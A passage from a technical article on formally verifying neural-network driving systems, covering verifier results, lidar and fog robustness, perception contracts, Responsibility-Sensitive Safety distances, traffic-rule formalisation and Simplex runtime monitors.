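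Training for certification also lowers accuracy. One of Kaulen's networks, trained to tolerate changes of 2/255, classifies 84 per cent of the unmodified test images correctly, with a proof for 66 per cent. The same design trained to tolerate changes of 8/255 classifies 57 per cent correctly, with a proof for 35 per cent. The images are small and fall into ten categories, so classifying them is much easier than interpreting a street scene.

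Verifiers can also be wrong. The 2025 competition included 50 problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, so none had a valid proof. NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 of them, and CORA did so for 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples.

### A racing car with a lidar

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) included a sensor in the control loop. A small F1/10 race car drove at about 2.4 metres per second along corridors with right-angled turns. A network with two hidden layers set the steering angle from lidar distance measurements. The car had to stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take one corner.

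A full scan from the car's lidar has 1,081 rays. The verifier Verisig completed proofs for ten of twelve networks with 21 rays, nearly completed one with 41, and completed none with 61. For the 41-ray attempt, Ivanov and colleagues cut the 20-centimetre range of starting positions into 100 strips. Each strip took more than three hours on average, and they stopped two after 24 hours without a result.

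The network accounted for only about a tenth of the computing time. Most of the rest went to modeling the car's motion and the lidar. A ray that points near a corner may hit one wall or another depending on where the car is, and each wall has its own formula for the distance. The verifier has to follow every combination of walls the rays could hit, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of rays. When a ray is nearly parallel to a wall, a tiny uncertainty in the car's heading also becomes a large uncertainty in the measured distance.

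Ivanov and colleagues then had each of the twelve 21-ray networks drive the real car ten times in a corridor with the same dimensions as the model. The ten verified networks completed 90 of 100 runs without hitting a wall when the researchers covered the reflective surfaces, but only 64 when they left them uncovered. One verified network crashed in all ten of its runs.

The proofs assumed that every lidar ray returns the distance to the nearest wall. A shiny surface can deflect the laser so that nothing comes back, and the lidar then reports open space. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation by deleting five rays near the corner, but the training methods they tried did not produce a network that could handle the missing rays. A faster verifier would have helped with the 1,081 rays but would not have prevented these crashes, because the proofs relied on a wrong description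 of what the sensor could report.

### Why fog is not a small change to every pixel

The geometry of a corridor gives a formula for each lidar ray, but no comparable formula exists for a camera image of a street. Verifiers therefore usually start from a particular photograph and let every pixel change independently by up to a small amount ε. The allowed images then form a box, which suits bound propagation.

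Verification can fail to give a useful bound for a driving network even when it covers only very small changes in pixel brightness. In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 234,136 parameters to find the centre of a Lego road in a greyscale image of 112 by 112 pixels. With ε = 0.001 on the normalised brightness scale, the verifier NNV could only bound the network's estimate of the horizontal position between pixels 9 and 107. With ε = 0.01, the range covered the whole image. Adding the robustness requirement to the training objective did not narrow the ranges. Bukhari and colleagues interpret the wide ranges as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes, but a verifier that overestimates the range of possible outputs could also produce them.

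Even a tighter bound would not cover changes in weather or light. Suppose a patch of road has brightness 0.7 by day and 0.1 at night. A box around the daytime image must let that patch change by 0.6 to include the night image. If every pixel can change that much, the box also includes images in which the lane markings have vanished or moved a metre to the left. No network could steer correctly on all of them, so the proof must fail, however well the network drives at night. Ghalan and colleagues likewise object that a box large enough to include night also includes images that no camera can form. But a box small enough for a proof to succeed may not even include images taken in a light mist.

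Other researchers have tried to describe physical changes directly. In the MetaRoom problems in VNN-COMP, a verification tool tries to prove that a network still recognises an object after the camera moves. α,β-CROWN proved 94 of 100 in 2025, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

A more ambitious approach uses a second network to generate the images. In another set of VNN-COMP problems, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces an image of a vehicle at that distance. The verifier checks whether the first network estimates the distance correctly from the image. Only these five inputs vary, and in 2025 three tools decided all 21 problems, with nine proofs and twelve counterexamples. But the proofs cover only images the generator can produce, which are at most 64 by 64 pixels. These may not include a vehicle unlike any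 in the generator's training data.

For the requirement "brake if a pedestrian is in the way", the set would have to contain every possible image of a pedestrian. People carry umbrellas, push bicycles, crouch behind parked cars and wear costumes, and a street lamp or a dirty lens changes how they look. Listing examples doesn't define the set, because the next pedestrian will produce an image that is not on the list. A rule that correctly sorted all possible images into those with and without a pedestrian would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, and engineers could use it in the car instead of the network. If they use another trained network as the definition, the proof shows only that the two networks agree.

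Verifiers therefore prove properties of the neighbourhoods around images already collected. Bukhari and colleagues list the "lack of real guarantees for unseen data" among the lessons of their project.

### Steering in fog, at night and in low sun

In the steering study mentioned earlier, Ghalan and colleagues avoided the pixel box by describing each disturbance with a single number. The driving simulator they used, CARLA, can render the same view twice, once in clear weather and once in fog. From the two images they built the family

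$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{fog}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

The network receives the clear image at s = 0, the fogged image at s = 1, and a blend of the two for values in between. The verifier therefore has one unknown, s, instead of thousands of pixels. Night and low sun are modelled the same way.

Two of the four networks steered on the highway and two on the urban arterial road. On each road, one had trained only in clear weather and the other in all four conditions. Each network had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU units. Ghalan and colleagues kept them small because bound propagation takes more computation on larger networks.

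The requirement was that no part of the car leaves its lane, which gives a centred car 0.668 metres on either side. If the steering is off by a constant angle Δδ for T seconds, a car with speed v and wheelbase L drifts sideways by

$$y = \frac{v^2T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta.$$

With y = 0.668 metres, v = 8.94 m/s, L = 3.005 metres and T = 1.85 seconds, the largest tolerable error is the 0.84 degrees mentioned earlier. Ghalan and colleagues fitted T to the steering errors at which simulated cars began to leave the highway lane, rather than deriving it from physics, and used the same value on the arterial.

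The verifier bounded how far a disturbance could shift the steering from the network's output on the clear image. It computed this bound at one point for every 1.6 seconds of driving, or 133 points on the arterial. At each point it split the range of s into 16 pieces to keep the bounds tight, and s could differ from point to point. A network counted as certified if the shift, averaged over the whole route, could not exceed 0.84 degrees. Each case took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

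For comparison, each network also drove three laps in each condition at full strength. The table gives the verifier's verdict and, where the car stayed in the lane, its largest distance from the lane centre. The clear condition has no verdict because it is the reference for the others.

| Road and training (relu units) | Clear | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only (5,152) | 0.28 m | 0.40 m, certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
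| Highway, all conditions (15,456) | 0.12 m | 0.11 m, certified | 0.26 m, certified | 0.16 m, certified |
| Arterial, clear only (50,944) | 0.42 m | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Arterial, all conditions (101,888) | 0.40 m | 0.59 m, not certified | 0.30 m, not certified | 0.67 m, certified |

The verifier's verdict matched the drive in ten of the twelve cases with a disturbance, and no certified network left its lane. In the other two cases, fog and night on the arterial, the network drove cleanly but the verifier did not certify it. Loose bounds were not the cause, because the verifier had found specific sequences of fog or darkness, varying in strength from point to point, that pushed the average shift to about 1.2 times the limit. A simulated drive could not have included these sequences because it applies the same strength along the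 whole road.

Ghalan and colleagues give most weight to the arterial network that trained only in clear weather. Its average shift was 0.69 of the limit in full-strength fog and 0.37 in full-strength low sun, so a calculation at full strength alone would have certified the network for both conditions. The shift was largest at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the limit at fog strength 0.41 and 1.87 times at low-sun strength 0.60.

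These results support checking the whole range of strengths, but they do not show that the calculation found crashes that driving had missed, because the network had already left its lane on every lap at full strength. A worse shift at strength 0.41 also cannot explain why a car left the road at strength 1. The average shift seems to be an imperfect measure of safety, since it was within the limit on drives that failed. Nobody has yet driven the intermediate strengths, which Ghalan and colleagues leave to future work. The fog result is also very close to the limit, and a shift of 1.01 would fall within it if T were 1.83 seconds instead of 1.85.

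Averaging over a whole route is the weak point, because a steady pull to the left in one bend and an equal pull to the right in another cancel out, though either could take the car out of its lane. Ghalan and colleagues first tried judging each network by its single worst image, but that rejected networks that drove well. The average also measures only what the disturbance adds, not how well the network steered to begin with. On the arterial, the certified drive in low sun used up the whole 0.668 metres, while the uncertified drive at night used less than half. The certificate is a proof about average steering along a recorded route, and the claim that the car stays in its lane depends on the certificate's agreement with the simulated drives.

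A blend also only approximates lighter fog. Real fog hides distant objects much more than near ones. Suppose full fog lets through 90 per cent of the light from a nearby kerb and 10 per cent from a distant sign. A half-and-half blend lets through 95 and 55 per cent. Fog of half the density would let through 95 and 32 per cent, and no uniform fog matches the blend at both distances. Ghalan and colleagues had tried a standard physical formula for fog. Its images resembled CARLA's reasonably well, but the network reacted to them far more strongly than to the simulator's own fog, so images that look similar to a person may still affect the network differently.

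All of these results cover only steering, in simulation at 20 mph with no other traffic. The measurements exclude the arterial's two intersections, where a conventional controller drove the car.

### Perception contracts

Engineers can prove something about a car with a camera without describing any images, by splitting the system in two. The perception network turns images into a few quantities, such as the distance to the car ahead, and the other part decides what to do with them. A perception contract is a stated limit on the network's error. The engineers prove that the car is safe as long as the error stays within that limit, and measure how often it does.

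In the earlier braking example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second could accelerate only with at least 42.8 metres available. Suppose the camera never overestimates the distance by more than 2 metres. If the controller subtracts 2 metres from every reading, the true distance is at least as large as the number it uses, so the earlier proof still applies. The car may now accelerate only when the reading is at least 44.8 metres. A real contract would also have to limit the error in the speed. The perception network can be any size, because the proof does not depend on its internal workings.

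To check the contract, engineers compare the camera's distance estimates with those from a more accurate instrument on the same car, or with the true distances in a simulator, and count how often the error exceeds the limit. The theorem has the form "if the error stays below 2 metres, the car does not crash". No theorem proves that the error stays below 2 metres, so that part of the argument is statistical. Engineers can then claim that the car will crash only if the contract fails, and estimate how often it fails on roads like those in the sample.

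The estimated failure rate has to be very low to be useful. A camera taking ten images per second produces 36,000 in an hour, so a contract that fails on one image in ten thousand fails 3.6 times an hour on average. Most of those failures might do no harm, since one bad reading rarely causes a crash. But errors tend to come in runs, because the glare that hides a car in one image is still there in the next.

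A larger limit makes the contract hold more often, but the car has to keep a greater distance. At 20 metres that distance would be impractical, while at 10 centimetres the car could drive normally but the contract would fail constantly. A single limit also may not suit every kind of error. When Ivanov and colleagues compared the racing car's lidar with the model, more than 90 per cent of the rays that came back normally were within 5 centimetres of the prediction, but a ray lost to a reflection could be wrong by metres. Similarly, if a camera misses a pedestrian entirely, there is no distance estimate from which to subtract a margin.

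### Solver capacity or the description of disturbances

Ladner and colleagues call complete verification "a major computational bottleneck" for networks trained to be robust, based on the 2,994 questions that timed out. Ghalan and colleagues say that for automated driving, the limit is how disturbances are modelled, not the solver.

Each view fits the problems its supporters work on. In VNN-COMP, the set of inputs is part of the problem statement, so the only remaining limit is computing time. Ghalan and colleagues chose sets with one unknown per image, which are easy to bound, and a more elaborate version of their algorithm ran far longer with almost no gain. But they had also kept their networks small so that the bounds would be practical to compute. They want to add rain, snow, glare and combinations of these, each of which would add another unknown. A production system with several cameras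 and a large transformer would be far harder still to verify.

Solvers are improving. When researchers first checked the aircraft collision networks, single problems took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. Because verification is NP-complete, some networks will always take too long to verify unless someone finds a fast method for every NP-complete problem. Developers can, however, train networks to be easier to verify if they accept some loss of accuracy.

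There is no such record of progress in describing images. The best descriptions so far cover one disturbance between two renderings, or the output of one generator, and each leaves open whether real conditions fall inside the set. Better descriptions also make the solver's work easier, as the single number for fog did, but a faster solver does not improve a description. Ghalan and colleagues are right that the description is what limits proofs for small networks facing one measurable disturbance. For a full driving system, both the description and the solver limit them. Even with an unlimited solver, engineers could verify a network against the wrong set of images, as Ivanov and colleagues did for a car that then drove into a wall in all ten runs.

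## Specification: stating what safe driving is and what others may do

Even with perfect sensing and an unlimited solver, engineers would still have to specify what to prove, and arguably they cannot do this satisfactorily for ordinary traffic. A proof needs an exact definition of safe driving and limits on what other road users may do. Loose limits often leave the car with no action that is safe against everything they allow, while real people sometimes break tight limits, and then the theorem no longer applies. A guarantee would therefore hold only while other road users behave as assumed.

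A proof needs an exact requirement, since no theorem prover can check "drive with reasonable care". But the requirement doesn't have to cover all of driving. The single-lane highway proof covered only collisions between cars in the same lane. Engineers can prove that a system meets a narrow requirement like that and argue for the rest of its safety in other ways. The claims about other road users need closer examination, starting with the simplest requirement, "never collide".

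### A car can be hit whatever it does

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time. They describe a car on a motorway with other cars close in front, behind and on both sides. If the surrounding cars steer into it, it has nowhere to go, so none of its actions is absolutely safe, however good its software is. The car cannot simply avoid such positions, because they arise on every busy motorway.

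This rules out "never collide" only if the environment model lets neighbouring drivers do anything that is physically possible. An engineer could exclude drivers who steer into the car, and the proof might then succeed. But Fulton and colleagues point out that a model that lets other drivers choose among actions must include every action they might take. Otherwise the proof does not cover what they actually do.

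On a two-way street, a workable model has to assume that oncoming drivers keep to their own side. Two cars each travelling at 50 km/h toward each other close the last 20 metres in about 0.7 seconds, so if one swerves at that point, the other has hardly any time to respond. Drivers sometimes break this assumption. In July 2026, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, a car in Los Angeles struck a pedestrian, crossed the double yellow lines and hit a Waymo robotaxi.

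### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who work at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a different requirement: the car must never cause a crash. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It formalises five rules:

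1. Do not run into the car ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on right of way when another road user fails to give it.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

RSS defines a safe distance for each pair of road users. If they are closer than that, the situation is dangerous, and each must make a prescribed "proper response", which for a following car means braking. Two cars cannot collide without first being in a dangerous situation. If they collide, RSS assigns the blame to whichever did not respond properly.

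For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12A\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+A\rho)^2}{2b}-\frac{v_f^2}{2B}\right]_+ .$$

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. A is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time, b is the least it will brake afterwards, and B is the most the front car may brake. The brackets with a plus sign mean that a negative result counts as zero. This is the same condition as in the single-lane highway proof, with the response time in place of the interval between decisions.

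Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, A = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 15.25 metres during its response time and reaches 31 m/s. It then needs another 120.1 metres to stop, for a total of 135.4 metres. The front car stops in 56.3 metres, so the minimum distance between them is about 79 metres. If b is 6 m/s² instead, the rear car needs 80.1 metres to brake, and the minimum distance falls to about 39 metres.

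As in the earlier braking proofs, an inductive argument extends this to a trip of any length. The car starts driving only when the distance is safe. If the distance becomes unsafe, the car is still far enough back at that moment for its proper response to work, so it will not hit the front car before the distance is safe again or the rear car has stopped. Once stopped, it may not move off until the distance is safe. The same reasoning applies to every later dangerous situation.

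In heavy traffic, the car calculates a separate limit on its acceleration for each neighbour and obeys the strictest. This works because the rules never conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that adding a reasonable-looking rule could easily create a conflict. If the car also had to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another.

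RSS treats sideways movement similarly. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways, and the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. When cars drive side by side, the lengthways distance is already unsafe, so a car that drifts towards its neighbour must stop its sideways movement.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there would be no collisions if everyone followed the rules. Their original proofs were not checked by computer. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X to check the longitudinal part.

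No list of RSS rules covers all of driving. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, notes that each kind of situation needs its own rule and proof, and that there are a huge number of situations. He still thinks the work is worthwhile, because each proof remains valid once it is done. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) extended the approach with what it describes as the first formal framework for proving control strategies safe at intersections.

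### How much depends on the assumed braking

The table gives the minimum distance at 30 m/s for different braking assumptions, with the response time and acceleration from the example above.

| Rear car brakes at | Front car brakes at up to 8 m/s² | Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | Front car stops instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 3 m/s² | 119 m | 130 m | 175 m |
| at least 4 m/s² | 79 m | 90 m | 135 m |
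| at least 6 m/s² | 39 m | 50 m | 95 m |

Every distance in the table has a valid proof, but the proof does not show which row or column matches the road. Suppose engineers assume that the front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most, so their car follows 79 metres behind. If the front car then brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car will, in the worst case, run into it at about 34 km/h.

Even the meaning of b is open to interpretation. Hasuo treats it as comfortable braking, so raising it from 4 to 6 m/s² is a decision to brake harder when necessary. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) treats it as the weakest braking the car might have. Raising it is then a claim about tyres, brakes and road surface, and the claim may be wrong.

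A car cannot know how hard the one ahead can brake, so it must assume a maximum braking rate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a higher rate covers more real situations but makes the car drive more defensively. If the rate were infinite, the car would have to treat every car in front as if it were standing still. The researchers want regulators to set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads.

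Koopman, Osyk and Weast examined the formula in a joint project that Intel, then Mobileye's owner, supported. They list many reasons a car may brake less well than expected, including hot brakes, worn tyres, a downhill slope and a bend that uses up some of the tyres' grip. Two cars on the same road can also have very different grip, for example if the front car brakes in a cleared tyre track while the one behind, slightly to the side, is on ice.

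In one calculation, two cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). If the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more (g is about 9.8 m/s²) and the front car at no more than 1 g, the rear car must stay 41 metres back. If the rear car is on ice and may manage only 0.05 g, it must stay 695 metres back. A system that always allowed for ice would leave impractically long gaps on a motorway in summer.

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small ones, each with its own limits on braking, slope and so on. Engineers prove the car safe within each small domain, and the car switches between them as conditions change. This makes the distances practical in good weather, but the proof holds only if the car has chosen the right domain. Koopman and colleagues accept that the car can be right about this only with some probability.

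Koopman and colleagues also found a case in which the formula gives too short a distance. The original proof assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear car. Suppose instead that both travel at 30 m/s, but the front car can brake at only 4 m/s² and the rear car brakes at 8 m/s². The formula gives a minimum distance of zero, because the rear car would stop well before the place where the front car stops. But the rear car may still be accelerating during its half-second response time while the front car is already braking, so it needs a gap of about 1.9 metres to avoid a collision while both are moving. They added a term to the formula to cover such cases.

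Under loose limits, a car following another still has a safe action, which is to stay much further back. In dense traffic, other drivers will move into the gap, and the car has to fall back again. When the car faces an oncoming vehicle or is boxed in on a motorway, it cannot realistically keep enough distance to be safe under loose limits, so the proof has to rely on tight ones.

### Errors in sensing

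The formula takes the distance and both speeds as given. If the rear car overestimates the front car's speed by 1 m/s in the first example, the calculated distance is about 4 metres too short. As with a perception contract, a margin can allow for such an error but not for a car that the sensors miss.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing separately. They propose independent sensor systems, so that one can detect what another misses, and they estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate the combination. This argument is statistical, unlike the proof for the driving rules, and it depends on the sensor systems not failing at the same time for the same reason, as they might in heavy spray.

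### A child behind a van

Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van into a car's path. If the car responds after half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², it can stop within 10 metres from 30 km/h, or within 5 metres from 19 km/h. To stop within 1 metre, it must be travelling at less than 6 km/h. A child could step out from behind any parked vehicle at any moment, so a car that guaranteed to stop in time would have to pass every parked vehicle at walking pace. Koopman and colleagues say that treating every parked car as hiding a child would cause constant gridlock.

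A similar problem arises at a junction where a building blocks the view. If the car needs three seconds to cross and can see 42 metres up the road, it is safe from hidden cars travelling at up to 50 km/h. A hidden car doing 80 km/h could be 67 metres away and still reach it in time to hit it. However far the car can see, a hidden vehicle going fast enough could hit it. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes how to bound the set of places that hidden vehicles could reach, so that the car can plan a path that avoids those places. Calculating this bound requires assuming how fast hidden vehicles travel.

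RSS requires the car to allow for a road user in every hidden place, except in situations it defines as unreasonable, such as a hidden car going far too fast. The car may also assume that a hidden pedestrian will not move faster than a set limit. If a child runs out faster than that and the car cannot stop, the car has still followed the rules and is not responsible under RSS.

Many people would expect a careful driver to slow down anyway if the van were parked outside a school. Koopman and colleagues suggest the car should adjust its assumptions to the circumstances. The risk of a child running out is low in the middle of the night and higher when children are nearby, and a ball rolling into the road should make the car slow down sharply. This is closer to how people drive, but the car now relies on an estimate of how likely a hidden child is, and that estimate may be too low.

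### Crashes for which nobody is to blame

Under RSS, a crash can also be nobody's fault. For example, a car may be following another on a motorway at the distance RSS requires when the front car swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary vehicle. The required distance relies on the front car needing some distance to stop, but the stationary vehicle has already stopped. At 30 m/s with a gap of 39 metres, the following car could hit it at more than 80 km/h even if it brakes at 8 m/s².

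In this case, the following car was allowed to assume that the front car would keep a safe distance from anything ahead. The front car did not, but it was not involved in the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that the crash would not have happened if everyone had followed the rules. They reject the alternative of always leaving enough room to stop behind a stationary vehicle, because it would not allow normal motorway driving.

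The fifth rule makes the car responsible for some crashes for which it would otherwise be blameless. If another driver fails to respond properly, the car must brake or swerve to avoid a collision when it can do so without breaching its obligations to everyone else. It has no duty to move into a gap slightly shorter than the safe distance, even if that is the only way to avoid the crash and the driver behind would probably slow down. Under RSS, the car is then blameless for a crash it could probably have avoided.

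"Never be to blame" is therefore a weaker requirement than most people would choose, and a car that meets it may still crash often. How often depends on how frequently other people break the assumed limits and what the car does when they do.

### IEEE 2846 and reasonably foreseeable behaviour

In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on what safety models should assume about other road users. An overview by IEEE (2022) defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". A car ahead that brakes hard meets this definition. Hasuo gives the example of a car that stops dead because a comet hits it, which is possible but can be left out of the assumptions.

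The standard lists a minimum set of assumptions for each of several common situations. When the car follows another road user, its model must include a limit on how hard that road user may brake. For a crossing pedestrian, the model must include limits on the pedestrian's speed, response time and how quickly they change direction. Other situations include intersections with a blocked view.

IEEE 2846 gives these limits as symbols, such as β_max for the maximum braking rate, without values. In early 2022 regulators had set very few of these values. German rules allowed an automated car to assume that the vehicle in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s². Using that limit would increase the distance in the first example from 79 to 90 metres.

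Research does not settle the values either. In the studies that IEEE reviewed, people walked over crossings at an average of 1.5 to 1.9 m/s. One study recorded a maximum of 4.6 m/s among people crossing where they shouldn't, and other research gave a maximum running speed of 12.4 m/s, about as fast as the best sprinters. A limit of 2 m/s would exclude anyone who runs across the road, while a limit of 12.4 m/s would make the car allow for anyone on the pavement moving as fast as a top sprinter. The definition sets no threshold for how rare a behaviour must be before it may be left out of a model.

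A later IEEE document, 3321-2024, gives guidance on choosing and validating the values. The working group's page, IEEE's *WG*, states that the original standard leaves out errors in perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. The original standard does make the assumptions visible, so a regulator can ask a manufacturer which limit it chose and why.

### When traffic rules conflict

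RSS covers collisions, but a car must also obey traffic law, and sometimes it must break one rule to satisfy another. Suppose a lorry has stopped in the car's lane and the road has a solid centre line. A car that must never cross a solid line will wait behind the lorry indefinitely, causing no collision but blocking the road.

RSS can handle the oncoming traffic. The required distance is the sum of both cars' stopping distances, assuming that the car on the wrong side of the road brakes harder. With the response time and acceleration used above, if an oncoming car approaches at 14 m/s (50 km/h) and brakes at 4 m/s², and the overtaking car moves at 5 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s², they need about 41 metres between them.

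Whether the car may cross the line at all is a separate question. *Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia, 2021) describes one approach, a rulebook, which ranks requirements by importance. The car may then break a less important rule to satisfy a more important one, for example by stopping in a no-parking zone when continuing would be dangerous.

Ranking alone does not solve the problem of the lorry. If obeying the solid line ranks above making progress, the car never passes, but if progress ranks higher, the car may cross solid lines whenever that saves time. Engineers could add an exception for a blocked lane, but a lorry waiting at a red light also blocks its lane, and the car should not overtake it. They would have to define the exception so that it covers deliveries but not queues. Human drivers tell the two apart from clues such as hazard lights,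 an empty cab or an open rear door, which are hard to list in full.

A police officer waving traffic through a red light raises a different difficulty. Formal traffic rules often use temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over time. The basic rule could be written

$$\Box\,(\text{red} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{enter}),$$

where the box means "at all times", the arrow means "implies" and ¬ means "not". The exception takes only one more term:

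$$\Box\,(\text{red} \wedge \neg\,\text{waved} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{enter}).$$

The logic is now correct, but the car still has to decide whether "waved" is true. The person might be a police officer, a construction worker or a passer-by greeting a friend, and the gesture might be for the next lane. Engineers have no formal definition of which images show an officer waving a car through, or of which show a pedestrian. A car that misses the gesture holds up traffic, while one that detects a gesture that isn't there drives through a red light, even though it has a proof that it obeyed the rule.

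Under RSS, a traffic light gives the road with the green light priority over the road with the red. A car with a green light must still brake, if it has room, for a car stuck in the junction. An officer's signal reverses the priorities, so the car must recognise the signal before it can work out which distances are safe.

### Translating traffic law into logic

Researchers have written formal versions of many traffic rules by hand. They published temporal-logic versions of rules for interstate roads in 2020 and for intersections in 2022, both cited in the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025). Experts take a long time to write these formulas and must revise them when the law changes or the car moves to another country.

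Language models could speed this up. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes TR2MTL, a system that uses GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to translate German and international traffic rules into a temporal logic that can express deadlines. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) presents a method for translating traffic rules into Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules.

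Applying a legal rule requires knowing when it applies. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, tested how well a language model could identify the situations covered by 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law. They defined 227 labels for features of a traffic situation, such as "T-intersection", and had people mark which labels each provision covers. They then had a model with eight billion parameters, small for 2026, label the same provisions.

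Without special training, the model found about 96 per cent of the correct labels, but only 19 per cent of the labels it assigned were correct. It tended to add labels for things that often occur together. If a provision mentioned traffic lights, the model often added "intersection" or "crosswalk" even when the provision specified neither. Jian and colleagues trained a short set of extra inputs for each label, which raised the share of correct assignments to 76 per cent while the model still found 95 per cent of the correct labels.

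They also had the model write out what a car must and must not do in 896 combinations of road features, drawn from 5,897 recorded traffic scenarios. Their method improved accuracy by 37 per cent for obligations and 38 per cent for prohibitions. They measured accuracy by how closely the model's text matched human-written requirements in wording and meaning. These scores are useful for comparing methods, but they don't show that two requirements are logically equivalent. For example, "do not overtake" and "do overtake" share most of their words but have opposite meanings. Before a requirement could be used in a proof, somebody would still have to check it, and it would have to be an exact formula instead of a sentence.

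A larger model would probably make fewer mistakes, but it could not resolve questions that the law leaves open, such as what counts as reasonable care or how long a lorry must stand still before a driver may pass it. A legislature, regulator or court has to answer those questions. Until one does, any formula that answers them reflects its author's interpretation.

Other researchers check driving decisions against formal models. *SanDRA* (2025) checks a language model's driving decisions by calculating reachable sets. This avoids having to verify the language model itself, but the check is only as good as its rules and the limits it assumes on other road users' behavior.

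A car may also break a rule that is clear and familiar. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 over school bus safety violations. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports that Waymo had already issued a software recall in 2025, and that NHTSA is using the new query to examine whether it worked. With a formal version of the school bus rule, engineers could search recorded drives for violations automatically. To guarantee that no violations will occur, they would also have to prove that the car recognises a stopped school bus and that its driving policy always responds by stopping.

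## Runtime monitors: proving the guard instead of the driver

Engineers can prove that a car obeys a safety rule even if they can't prove anything about the network that drives it. To do this, they put a runtime monitor between the network and the car's controls. The monitor is a separate, much simpler program that checks every action the network proposes and overrides any that could break the rule. The engineers then have to prove only that the monitor and its fallback action, such as full braking, keep the car safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as a practical complement to design-time checks, particularly where complete verification of a realistic learned system is infeasible.

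In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the computer scientist Lui Sha illustrates the principle with two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. The fast program may only rearrange the list, and a checker tests whether the result is in order. If the result is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the list. The output is therefore correct whatever is wrong with the fast program.

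A driving command is harder to check because nobody can tell whether a steering angle is correct just by looking at it. But Sha points out that a system can safely carry out a command of unknown quality if it can still recover afterwards.

### One control cycle

The car from the earlier braking example travels at 20 m/s, has guaranteed braking of 5 m/s², and makes a decision every tenth of a second. Here it is 42.5 metres from the point it must not pass, and its fallback is full braking.

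1. The sensors and perception software estimate the car's speed and the distance available.
2. The driving policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s².
3. The monitor calculates where this would leave the car at the next decision: 2 metres further on, travelling at 20.2 m/s.
4. It checks whether the fallback would still work from there. Stopping would take another 40.8 metres, for a total of 42.8, which is too far.
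5. The monitor blocks the command and brakes. The car can still stop within 40 metres.

If the policy had proposed holding its speed, the total would have been 42 metres, and the monitor would have let the command through.

The monitor has to look ahead because a crash can become unavoidable before the car has broken any rule. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer avoid it. For simple systems, engineers can work out a formula for the recoverable states in advance. For complex ones, the monitor can simulate the fallback during each cycle, although a longer simulation is more sensitive to errors in the model.

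### Switching to a backup controller

The example above uses the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches control from an unverified controller to a verified backup. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this architecture to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, and describes the main design problem as the rule for when to switch.

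Sha cites the Boeing 777 as an example of the same principle. Its normal flight software is complex, and its secondary controller uses control laws developed for the older 747. The normal software should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

In the traditional design, the backup controller stays in control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to the neural network and retrain it while the system runs. Returning control too readily can make the car alternate between the two controllers, which passengers would feel as repeated hard braking.

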